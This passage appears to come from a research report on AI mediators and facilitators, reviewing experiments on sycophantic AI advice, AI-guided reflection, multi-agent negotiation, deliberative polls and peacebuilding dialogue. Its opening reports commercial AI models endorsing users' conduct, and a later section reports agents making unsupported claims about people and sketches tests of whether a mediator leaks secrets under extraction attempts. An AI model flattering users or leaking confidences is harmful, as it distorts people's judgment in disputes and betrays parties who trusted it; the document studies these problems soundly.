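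The researchers then tested how such endorsement affects people. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with an AI over eight rounds. Half talked to a version that endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and half talked to a version that disapproved. Those who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior.

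The effects were larger in two experiments where people read a reply to a made-up dilemma and imagined being the person in the wrong. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who received endorsing replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. One likely reason is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

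The experiments compared a flattering AI with a disapproving one, so they can't separate the harm done by flattery from the good done by criticism. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. This is a problem for mediation because when a mediator reflects a party's anger back in private, the party may hear support, and no opponent is there to object. In a joint session, the other side's reaction makes that misunderstanding much less likely to last.

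Participants trusted the endorsing AI more and were more willing to use it again. In one of the experiments, endorsement also had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. An AI mediator presents itself as impartial, so its flattery could do more damage than a friend's. Tuning a mediator to get high ratings from users after private chats would probably make the problem worse.

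Lawyers say they already see something like this in settlement talks. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, brings in inaccurate or irrelevant case law and leads clients to second-guess their lawyers. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, reports that more clients now turn to AI for legal guidance before a lawyer is involved. These lawyers' advice competes with the chatbots', and clients are sometimes right to second-guess it. But the complaint about unrealistic expectations matches what the experiments would predict. If both parties have spent a week hearing from a chatbot that they will win, a mediator will need to ask about it early and may have to start by undoing those expectations.

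### Reflection before a group discussion

People can prepare privately with an AI without hardening their positions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police.

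Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and think through how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and not press anyone to change their mind. Others answered much the same questions in writing, on their own, and a third group watched an unrelated video.

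The researchers used an established index of discussion quality to score each discussion on how well people justified their views, respected one another and looked for common ground. Groups that had reflected with the AI scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31), so about 62% of the AI groups beat the median video group. Their advantage over groups that had reflected in writing was similar (d = 0.27). The gain over the video was larger in groups whose members disagreed at the start (d = 0.38), and there was no detectable gain in groups where nobody held an opposing view.

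Writing alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. People who think alone tend to collect reasons for what they already believe, and an outside question can interrupt that. The AI's questions also gave people a slightly better sense of why others disagreed with them, though most of this advantage faded by the end of the discussion.

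The same model, Google's Gemma 4, both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of a second Google model and had people check 108 messages, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. A better test would have the discussions scored by human raters who don't know which groups had used the AI.

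The AI also changed when people changed their minds.

| | AI reflection | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion (seven-point scale) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme members during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

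Nearly a third of the people who talked to the AI had changed their opinions before they met the group. That could be steering, which is a facilitator's influence on what a group decides, whether or not anyone intends it. Li and colleagues argue that it probably isn't, because opinions changed just as much overall without the AI. This is limited evidence by itself, since an AI could change opinions by the usual amount but in a different direction. More reassuringly, opinion on facial recognition and Medicaid shifted toward opposition in all three conditions, and the direction of change did not depend on whether people had used the AI. The AI seems to have brought forward a change that discussion would have produced anyway.

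That conclusion covers only three policies and one model with carefully neutral instructions. Opinions also converged somewhat more in the AI groups, and it's unclear whether that came from better arguments or from three people having had the same coach. A developer could test whether the experiment is sensitive enough to detect steering by having the AI favor one side on purpose.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

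Parties who prepare with their own AI may soon send it to negotiate for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents, meaning models that can take actions such as editing a booking. In its 77 scenarios, several users with competing requests shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The study compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could message one another.

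The teams generally did worse than a single shared agent. When dividing a computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 got 30% of the best possible value out of it, while the shared agent got 64%. In another setting, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user had a particular request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. The shared agent honored that request about twice as often as the teams did.

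In the group orders, one reason was that the agent placing the order had read the request beforehand only about half to two-thirds of the time, although the request almost always reached it. Another was that agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 itself judged those claims, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human judgment. Simple rules helped a lot. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of cases rerun without the block. In the clinic, teams with better instructions even outperformed the shared agent.

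The users in these scenarios were simulated and had no history with each other or reason to hide anything, so none of the scenarios was a real dispute. A landlord and a tenant might each prefer their own agent, even if it got worse results, because they could trust it with things they wouldn't tell the other side. The shared agent worked well partly because it saw every request in a single conversation. In mediation, that conversation would contain every party's secrets.

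### What an AI mediator must keep apart

Confidentiality makes people willing to speak in a caucus. Kim, in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*, warns that parties are compromising it themselves. A company that enters its case files or settlement proposals into a commercial chatbot may let an outside firm keep them. It may also accidentally give up attorney-client privilege, which keeps communication with a lawyer out of an opponent's hands. An AI mediator raises the same questions about who stores the transcripts and for how long.

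The AI also has to keep each party's secrets from the other. These include the lowest offer a party would accept, facts they have admitted and what they said in anger about the other side. Its proposals can also reveal them. If the seller says privately that they would pay a full refund to get the bad review taken down, and the AI immediately proposes that, the buyer can guess where the idea came from and ask for more.

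Bergen and Kraus avoid the problem by keeping each party's conversation separate, so the model can't reveal to one party what the other said. This also prevents it from spotting trades that depend on what the other party wants, so their system leaves that to the human mediator who reads the reports. A fully automated mediator could let each party talk to the AI in a separate chat and approve the exact wording of anything that leaves it. The part of the system that writes proposals would see only the approved text. This would also suit group discussions, where a facilitator may pass on a view that its holder doesn't want to voice.

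Telling a model to be discreet is a weaker safeguard, and developers who rely on it should test it. In the simplest test, one simulated party tells the model a secret in private, and the other tries to get it by asking for it, claiming to know it already, or pretending to be the mediator's supervisor. This test detects when the model reveals the secret outright, but not when it hints at it.

To check whether an AI mediator hints at what it was told in private, a tester could run the same dispute twice with a scripted seller who says the same things in the joint session both times. In one run, the seller privately tells the AI that they would pay a full refund, and in the other that they would never go above half. A reader then sees only the messages the AI sent to the buyer and guesses which secret the seller told. Over many pairs of runs, a reader who learns nothing from the messages will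 be right about half the time. If readers are right 80% of the time, the AI is leaking the secret, even if it never states it directly.

A mediator that passed this test perfectly would have learned nothing useful from the caucus, because nothing the seller said would have affected what it did next. Human mediators also have to balance keeping confidences against using what they hear, and they rely on judgment to do it. An AI could instead ask the party to mark each statement as one to share, use without revealing, or ignore. Testers could then require that the statements marked "ignore" have no effect on what the AI does, and measure how much the other side can work out about those it uses without revealing.

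## How deliberative polls structure a discussion

Deliberative polls also rely on privacy, but at a different point from caucuses. Participants argue openly in small groups, then give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, contrasts this with ordinary polls, which it says capture "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines."

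### A weekend in Dallas

America in One Room, a well-known deliberative poll, took place in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited a stratified random sample of 526 registered voters from around the country and a control group of 844. The control group answered essentially the same questions but got no materials and had no organized discussions.

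Before seeing any materials, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). They then received a briefing with the best evidence-based arguments for and against each one. A nonpartisan committee and experts with opposing views had checked the briefing for balance. Many of the proposals came from presidential candidates, but the briefing left out their names and parties so that participants couldn't simply side with their own party.

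The organizers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. The groups discussed each of five issue areas for 90 minutes and wrote questions about it. Experts who disagreed with one another answered those questions in a session with everyone present. Groups could also send factual questions to neutral fact-checkers. Participants rated the 47 proposals again just before going home.

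### What moderators do, and why nobody votes

A moderator's main job is to get the arguments heard. Moderators try to cover the briefing's points on both sides, ask the group for more, and encourage people to voice arguments for either side. They are trained not to hint at their own views. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Moderators elicit arguments from the group, whereas a mediator would elicit solutions.

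Moderators of deliberative polls never call for a show of hands or any other vote on the proposals, so participants can keep an unpopular opinion without obstructing the group or having to reveal it. They can also try out an argument without committing themselves to its conclusion. In citizens' juries, by contrast, up to about two dozen people try to agree on recommendations, and anyone who holds out makes that harder for the rest. The main thing a group in a deliberative poll has to produce together is its list of questions for the experts, and people can cooperate on that while disagreeing about the policy.

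Some pressure to conform probably remains, since people who have spent three days with the same dozen others may want to agree with them even on a confidential form. The organizers learn what each person thinks, but they don't get a statement that the group has accepted, which a town council or a divided workplace may need.

### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

In *Deliberative Trouble?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) gives the example of neighbors who meet after a school shooting to discuss gun control. Most of them tentatively favor stricter laws, and after talking they will probably favor them more strongly. Psychologists call this group polarization, meaning that a group's average opinion moves further in the direction it already leaned. It differs from partisan polarization, which is the distance between two political camps.

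Sunstein's explanation has two parts. If most people in the room lean one way, most of the arguments they hear will too. People also compare themselves with the others and shift their views to match. The deliberative poll addresses both. Its briefing, randomly mixed groups and opposing experts supply arguments that a like-minded group would miss, and its confidential questionnaire and ban on voting make it harder to conform. Fishkin and his colleagues add that people who expect to explain their reasons try harder to be accurate and put less effort into defending their side.

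Group polarization is also less consistent than Sunstein's example suggests. A review of 80 papers on deliberation, cited in *Beyond Polarization*, found that roughly as many reported more polarization as reported less. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had like-minded and mixed groups play a game about dividing money. They found that deliberation moderated people's preferences, although polarization had been expected.

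### What changed in Dallas, and what lasted

Republicans and Democrats were far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals. A proposal counted as far apart if at least 15% of each party were at opposite ends of the scale and a majority of each party was on the same side as its extremes. The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26. On 20, the change was statistically significant compared with the control group, including one proposal that both parties ended up favoring.

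| Average rating (0–10) | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade deal | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

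By the researchers' count, only one party moderated on 21 of the 26 proposals. On refugees, Democrats moved further toward their own end of the scale, but the gap shrank because Republicans moved much more in the same direction. On the newborn bond, both parties turned against the idea, but Democrats had supported it more to begin with. Bias in the briefing or among the moderators could explain this one-sided movement only if its direction changed with the subject, because participants moved left on four of the five issue areas and right on the economy.

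People who started at 0 or 10 moved toward each other on all 26 proposals. They could only move inward, so some of this movement would have happened without discussion. But all 26 changes remained significant when compared with the control group, which serves as a check on this.

Participants also rated their feelings toward each party on a "thermometer," where higher numbers are warmer. Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed. The Republicans with the most extreme policy views warmed to Democrats by 24 points, but there were only ten of them, and they had started at 5.

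In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up with both groups during the next year. Ten months after Dallas, opinions on the 26 proposals had moved most of the way back, and the long-term effect disappeared when they compared participants with the control group. They argue that this doesn't matter for public consultation, where a government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. But a facilitator who hopes to settle a quarrel with one good discussion needs the change to last.

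Other differences lasted longer. Participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. Shortly before the election, participants planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group.

That difference is surprisingly large for one weekend held a year earlier. The researchers showed that dropout hadn't made the two groups less alike, but the groups may have differed from the start. A model of voting built from the control group's earlier answers also predicted most participants' choices well. It underestimated support for Biden mainly among people with moderately liberal opinions. The weekend may therefore have changed fewer votes than the raw gap suggests.

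### Looking for distortions in 21 polls

A single event can't show whether discussion generally pushes people toward conformity. Researchers have examined this in 21 deliberative polls, with 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. They looked for three distortions: homogenization, where a group's opinions become more alike; polarization, in the group sense that Sunstein describes; and domination, where the group moves toward the opinions of its more socially advantaged members. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated, for each group and issue:

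Homogenization = s₁ − s₂

Polarization = (m₂ − m₁) × S

Domination = (m₂ − m₁) × R

Here m₁ and m₂ are the group's average opinion before and after, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how spread out the opinions are. S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. R is 1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below.

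Suppose a group's average moves from 0.60 to 0.65, its men averaged 0.70 at the start, and its standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The group scores 0.05 on all three measures, with domination measured by gender. The researchers also measured domination by education, by income, and by gender, education and income combined.

| Distortion | How often it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
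| Homogenization | 59.5% of cases | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination (range of the four measures) | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

If people had mainly been following the crowd or deferring to advantaged members, all three distortions should have occurred in well over half of the cases. Only homogenization occurred in more than half, and on average it was tiny. The average answer moved by about 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, so these results were not due to people simply keeping their opinions.

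The researchers concluded that participants had mostly weighed the arguments. The figures are stronger evidence against conformity than for that conclusion, since opinions that changed at random would also polarize about half the time. The scores also measure only how opinions moved, so a group can score zero on domination even if its best-educated members did most of the talking.

*Beyond Polarization* helps with the problem of random change, because its two large polls for Meta, the owner of Facebook, had control groups. People in the control groups became more alike just from answering the same survey twice, which might explain the slight homogenization in the 21 polls. The researchers also measured whether people changed places relative to one another, using Kendall's rank correlation:

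τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Ignoring ties, C is the number of pairs of people who stay in the same order, and D is the number who swap. Suppose three people rate a proposal 1, 5 and 9. If they later rate it 3, 5 and 7, they have moved closer together but kept their order, so τ is 1. If they instead rate it 5, 3 and 7, they have moved just as close together, but one of the three pairs has swapped, so τ is 0.33.

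People who deliberated changed places relative to one another more than the control group did on 97% of the questions in the 2022 poll and 93% in the 2023 poll. Random changes in how people fill in a survey should affect both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. The difference suggests that people reconsidered individually, because simple conformity would have drawn everyone toward the middle without changing their order.

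A third poll, of American students, offers some evidence about what changed participants' views. The researchers used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from 116 groups. Groups shifted toward the positions members had argued for, and this link was stronger when speakers supported their positions with examples and anecdotes. The link was not stronger when speakers raised new points. Even people who hadn't spoken on a topic tended to shift in the same direction, though slightly less. This poll had no control group, and groups that were already open to persuasion may have given better reasons.

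### A moderator without a person

All three of those polls ran on Stanford's online platform, where software moderates the discussion. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that the cost of trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants limits even well-funded human-run polls to a few hundred people. This limit is part of what Fishkin calls a trilemma, the difficulty of combining equality, deliberation and mass participation.

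Besides timing turns and prompting quiet members, the software introduces each proposal with some initial arguments for and against it, and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It asks the members whether they have covered the arguments on both sides, and they vote on whether to move on. At the end, they draft and rank questions for the experts. Members vote only on procedure, not on policy. Letting them decide when to move on keeps the software from judging what deserves more time, but a bored majority could cut off a minority member who still has a point to make.

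In the largest test in the United States, nearly 1,000 participants discussed climate change in 104 groups, with a control group of almost 700. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2025) reports that participants rated the platform at least as highly as people at other events had rated human moderators. Those events had different topics and participants, so the comparison is loose.

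A Finnish experiment, the Citizens' Parliament, compared human and automated moderators. The organizers randomly assigned 671 people to a discussion face to face with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or online with an automated moderator. Everyone met in groups of about ten, received the same briefing and could question experts. They discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drugs and two on fuel prices and taxes.

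Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings. *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament* (Lovio) reports that support for legalizing cannabis rose and support for lifting the tax on diesel fell. *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* (Herne and Grönlund) found that people also learned and became less polarized in each setting. The amount of opinion change differed slightly between settings, but the researchers concluded that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall. They had predicted this with Fishkin in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?* (Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues). The automated version was also considerably cheaper.

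This is the best evidence that software can replace a human moderator in a deliberative poll, but it applies only to software that manages turns and an agenda. A language model that comments on people's arguments could do better or worse.

### How much does the moderator matter?

If a program that mostly keeps time does as well as a trained person, as the Finnish result suggests, perhaps neither kind of moderator contributes much. Participants might instead change their minds because they read a good briefing, and because people who volunteer for such an event are unusually open-minded.

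Information alone does not seem to change people's opinions much. Fishkin and colleagues cite two experiments, by Farrar and colleagues and by Sandefur and colleagues, that separated the parts of a deliberative poll. People who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

Self-selection is harder to dismiss. The Finnish organizers drew a random sample of 30,000 people, and only 671 of them, about 2%, took part. In America in One Room, participants had to be willing to spend a long weekend in Dallas, while the control group only had to fill in questionnaires. Still, the two groups started out with similar views of people who strongly disagreed with them, and they did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about political knowledge. The Meta polls handle this problem better because the organizers randomly assigned people either to deliberate or only to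 answer the surveys. This makes the comparison fair, but the results still come from people who were willing to sign up.

Using AI could make participants even less typical. In a survey experiment, people were less willing to join a deliberation when they learned that AI would facilitate it, and they expected its quality to be lower. Those who saw AI as risky were particularly reluctant.

None of these experiments isolates the moderator's effect. That would require comparison groups with the same briefing, experts and questionnaires but no moderator. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (Perrault and Zhang, 2019) comes closer, with an online experiment that varied the amount of moderation. Participants thought the process was less fair when there was more moderation. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* (Jäske,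 Kulha and colleagues) covers a spring 2026 experiment with about 400 Finnish students, which varied whether AI helped them learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their viewpoints. The experiment may show which of those stages benefits from AI, but it doesn't vary the moderation.

All three Finnish settings used the same briefing, mixed groups, experts and confidential questionnaires, so these are the more likely source of the changes. Developers of AI facilitators who copy only the moderator's role may be copying the least important part of a deliberative poll.

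## What peacebuilding experiments show about dialogue between hostile groups

Participants in a deliberative poll usually disagree about policy. In peacebuilding, some participants may have lost relatives or homes to the other side, and a balanced briefing can't do much about that. Peacebuilders instead rely mostly on contact, where people from hostile groups do something together under favorable conditions, and structured dialogue, where each side tells its story and the other side listens.

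The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice when they meet as equals, cooperate, share a goal and have the backing of authorities they respect. Hundreds of studies have since linked contact to warmer feelings between groups, but only a handful of them involved groups in violent conflict.

### Mixed soccer teams in Iraq

In 2014, the Islamic State (ISIS) captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan. Many of them believe their Muslim neighbors helped ISIS. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) tested whether playing on the same team could reduce this distrust.

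Forty-two amateur Christian teams joined two-month leagues, and Mousa randomly assigned each team three extra players who were either all Muslim or all Christian. The leagues came close to Allport's conditions, since teammates had to cooperate to win and local Christian leaders supported the project. All the Muslim players had also fled ISIS, which probably made them easier to accept.

Christians on mixed teams treated the Muslims they met through soccer better. They were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season. Six months after the leagues ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week. Some were probably just training with old teammates, but 15% of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighborhood.

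Mousa found that playing on a mixed team had no detectable effect on Christians' behavior away from soccer. Christians from mixed teams were about as likely as those from all-Christian teams to use an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, attend a mixed dinner with dancing, or give $1 to a neutral charity instead of a Christian organization. They were also no more comfortable with Muslim neighbors and blamed Muslim civilians just as much for Christians' suffering, but they agreed more that dividing Iraqis by ethnicity and religion is arbitrary.

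The comparison is slightly biased against contact, because driving 40 minutes to Mosul takes more time, fuel and courage than voting for a prize. Players on mixed teams that reached the final behaved better toward Muslim strangers too, which suggests that very good experiences may carry over, but Mousa had not planned that analysis in advance. A facilitator who sees two groups getting along in a session shouldn't assume that they will get along outside it.

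### Being heard by the other side

*The power of being heard* (Bruneau and Saxe, 2012) split dialogue into speaking and listening and tested each separately. The first experiment involved 76 Mexican immigrants and 47 White Americans in Arizona, six months after the state passed a controversial law against illegal immigration. The second involved 65 Palestinians in Ramallah and 59 Israelis in Tel Aviv.

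Each participant talked to one member of the other group for 20 to 30 minutes, by text chat with a silent video link. One person wrote about the worst problems facing their own group, and the other summarized this in their own words without adding an opinion. Participants did not know that their partner worked for the researchers. In the Middle East, a control group read an essay from the other side and wrote one of their own, but had no partner.

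The table gives the average change in participants' attitudes toward the other group, on a 100-point scale.

| Participants | Told their own story | Summarized the other side's story | Read and wrote without a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican immigrants | +1.5 | −4.2 | Not tested |
| White Americans | +2.9 | +6.8 | Not tested |
| Palestinians | +8.2 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Israelis | +2.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

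In both places, the weaker group responded better to being heard and the stronger group to listening. However, the immigrants' small gain from speaking could be due to chance, and the differences between the three Israeli conditions were not statistically significant. Bruneau and Saxe also did not measure power, so another difference between the groups could explain the results. For example, many of the immigrants had difficulty reading and writing and may have disliked summarizing a translated essay.

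The Palestinian results are the most useful for facilitators. Palestinians in the control group, who had no partner, wrote at least as much about the same troubles, but their attitudes toward Israelis didn't change. Among those who had a partner, attitudes improved more when they thought the partner had summarized them well. How likable or sympathetic the partner seemed made no measurable difference. The partners summarized what they heard without endorsing it, which mediators call reflecting, though here it came from the other side instead of a neutral third party.

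None of the effects in the Middle East experiment lasted a week, and the benefits of reflecting in Maryland's courts didn't last either. One good conversation may help people get through a difficult session, but there is little reason to expect more from it.

Dialogue programs commonly give both sides the same exercises because that seems fair. If Bruneau and Saxe are right that an exercise's effect depends on a group's power, one side could benefit much more than the other. A facilitator could let the weaker side speak first and ask the stronger side to summarize what it heard before replying.

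### When a pleasant conversation misleads the weaker side

People can enjoy a conversation and still come away with a false idea of how the other side will treat them. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) divided students into a stronger and a weaker group. The groups first discussed either what they had in common or how they differed. The stronger group then had to distribute course credits, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

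After the two groups talked about what they had in common, members of the weaker group liked the stronger group more, paid less attention to the inequality and expected a fairer share. But the stronger group discriminated against them regardless of what the groups had discussed.

Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer tended to support social change less. This could mean that friendship makes people less likely to demand equality, but a survey can't rule out other explanations.

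Later research suggests that this wider effect is weak. *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies with a total of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. More contact was associated with slightly less perceived injustice (a correlation of −.07), less collective action such as protest (−.06) and less support for policies to reduce inequality (−.07). A correlation of −.07 accounts for about half of one percent of the differences between people. Depending on the outcome, 25% to 36% of the studies found a link in the opposite direction.

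Positive contact with the advantaged group may not have a pacifying effect. People who have more positive contact also tend to have less negative contact, and negative contact may be what moves people to protest. When Reimer and Sengupta controlled for negative contact, the link between positive contact and all three outcomes disappeared.

Contact may affect advantaged groups differently. UMass Amherst describes a survey of 12,997 people in 69 countries in which members of advantaged groups who had more contact with disadvantaged groups were more supportive of social change toward equality. So contact could help a disadvantaged group by winning it allies, even if it slightly weakened the group's own demands.

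The course-credit experiment remains a good warning for facilitators, because an AI trained to keep a discussion friendly could easily steer people toward common ground whenever they raise an unfair arrangement. Saguy and colleagues recommend discussing both what the groups share and the inequality between them. UMass Amherst's *Actively Addressing Inequalities Promotes Social Change* reports that a later international study found that both groups supported change more when they addressed inequality openly and the process met each group's psychological needs. A facilitator could also ask the stronger side exactly what it will do and later check whether it did.

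### Reconciliation and mental health in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's civil war killed more than 50,000 people between 1991 and 2002, and much of the violence was between neighbors. A local organization called Fambul Tok ("Family Talk" in Krio) holds forums where victims describe what happened to them and perpetrators ask for forgiveness without facing punishment.

Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015), in *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?*, tested these forums in an unusually large experiment. They matched 100 clusters of villages in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the program. In those clusters, Fambul Tok spent several months consulting chiefs, training a local committee in mediation and trauma healing, and encouraging people to take part. The process ended with a two-day bonfire ceremony that included testimony, prayers and dancing. Afterwards, Fambul Tok set up a women's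 group, a "peace tree" where villagers could settle disputes and, in some places, a communal farm.

*Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social programs, reports results from 2,383 people in 200 villages. The reconciliation program reduced negative feelings toward perpetrators by 30%, increased trust in former fighters by 22%, and strengthened social networks by 11%. People also joined more community groups and gave more to shared facilities such as health clinics.

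The same program made people's mental health worse. In villages that held the forums, 11% of people showed signs of clinical post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 8% elsewhere. Depression was 47% more common and anxiety 37% more common. Both the benefits and the harms lasted for nearly three years.

This is the most serious evidence against the assumption that talking about a painful past heals people. Cilliers and colleagues cite research which found that a single debriefing session doesn't help patients with post-traumatic stress disorder and may make them worse. A short, intense retelling brings the memory back without giving the person time to get used to it. Hearing other people's testimony can also be traumatic, so the harm may have reached villagers who never spoke.

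If the evaluation had measured only forgiveness and trust, the program would have looked like a clear success. Some villagers might still think the benefits outweighed the distress, but nobody could have told them about it beforehand, because few people had measured it. Fambul Tok offered far more preparation and follow-up than any chat-based dialogue would. Its follow-up brought people together but evidently didn't protect them from the distress, which probably needs treatment from someone trained to give it.

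### Training towns to settle their own disputes in Liberia

Peacebuilders can also work on disputes that might restart the violence, rather than on the war itself. Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014), in *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?*, studied a mass education campaign in Liberia, where land disputes are common and courts are weak. They randomly chose 86 of 246 towns to receive training in how to negotiate and mediate.

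A year later, the trained towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence. People who hadn't attended the training seemed to benefit too, perhaps because they dealt with neighbors who had. But residents of the trained towns also punished suspected wrongdoers outside the courts more often. A community that gets better at settling disputes without the courts may also feel freer to punish people itself.

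The Liberian approach suggests that an AI could instead coach people to handle their own disputes, so that they depend less on a mediator the next time. This would partly avoid the problem in Iraq, because people can use the skill with strangers.

### How an AI-supported collective dialogue works

Soccer leagues and village forums take months to organize, and each reaches people in one place. A collective dialogue is an online discussion in which many people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. The United Nations has run more than 60 of them since 2020, in countries including Libya, Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. Participants usually spend 15 minutes to an hour on about ten open questions. In Libya, the UN envoy Stephanie Williams used a collective dialogue during ceasefire negotiations.

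Konya, Thorburn and colleagues ran a more elaborate version from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilding organizations (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025).

Participants anonymously answered an open-ended question, such as what they wanted from world leaders, in Hebrew, Arabic or English. Google Translate translated each answer into the other two languages, and participants then voted on each other's answers. There were too many answers for anyone to read them all, so the software used the votes it had to estimate the missing ones.

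**Finding support on all sides.** The researchers scored each answer by its support in the group that liked it least:

a_min(s) = the smallest value of a(s, G) across all groups G

Here a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. Suppose 80 Israelis and 40 Palestinians vote on two statements. 95% of the Israelis and 40% of the Palestinians agree with the first, and 75% of each group agree with the second. The first statement ranks higher by overall support, 77% to 75%, but the second ranks much higher by minimum score, 75% to 40%.

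This score has a weakness. If the researchers also divide people by age, gender and religiosity, one wrong estimate for one small subgroup can eliminate a good statement. They therefore added a second method from Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to choose which reader-written corrections to display. It predicts each vote as follows:

predicted vote = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s

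In this formula, μ is how readily people agree in general, i_p is how readily this person agrees, and i_s is the statement's appeal regardless of side. f_p and f_s are the positions of the person and the statement along the main line of division. If one side is at +1 and the other at −1, a statement with an f_s of 0.5 gains half a point on one side and loses half a point on the other. A statement with an f_s near zero appeals equally to both. The researchers kept answers with a high i_s and an f_s near zero, along with those that passed the first test.

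GPT-4 models picked out the distinct ideas in these answers and wrote a clear version of each, keeping participants' own words where possible. Native speakers corrected the drafts, and representatives of each side reviewed them. All participants then rated and ranked every statement in a final vote that involved no AI. The final scores gave each side equal weight, regardless of how many participants it had.

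### What the peacebuilders agreed on

The researchers first ran separate rounds for Israeli Jews, for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and for Palestinian citizens of Israel. Israeli Jews went first because the first group had to start without any sign of goodwill from the others, and the organizers thought the stronger side should take that risk.

Each group listed its "red lines," meaning things it would not do or accept from the other side. Some of these matched. Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had independently said they would not talk about deporting Palestinians. The organizers shared such results with the other groups to build trust before the joint round.

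Israeli Jews would not accept anyone justifying the attack of October 7, 2023, and a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organizers worried that this red line would stop people from explaining why it happened. They worked out that justifying the attack means claiming it was morally right, while explaining it means describing its causes. People used this distinction throughout the rest of the process. It came from a conversation, and voting on existing answers would not have produced it.

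About 120 people took part in the joint round. For each statement, the table shows the lowest support it received in any of the three groups and where participants ranked it among the five statements in its set.

| Statement | Lowest support | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
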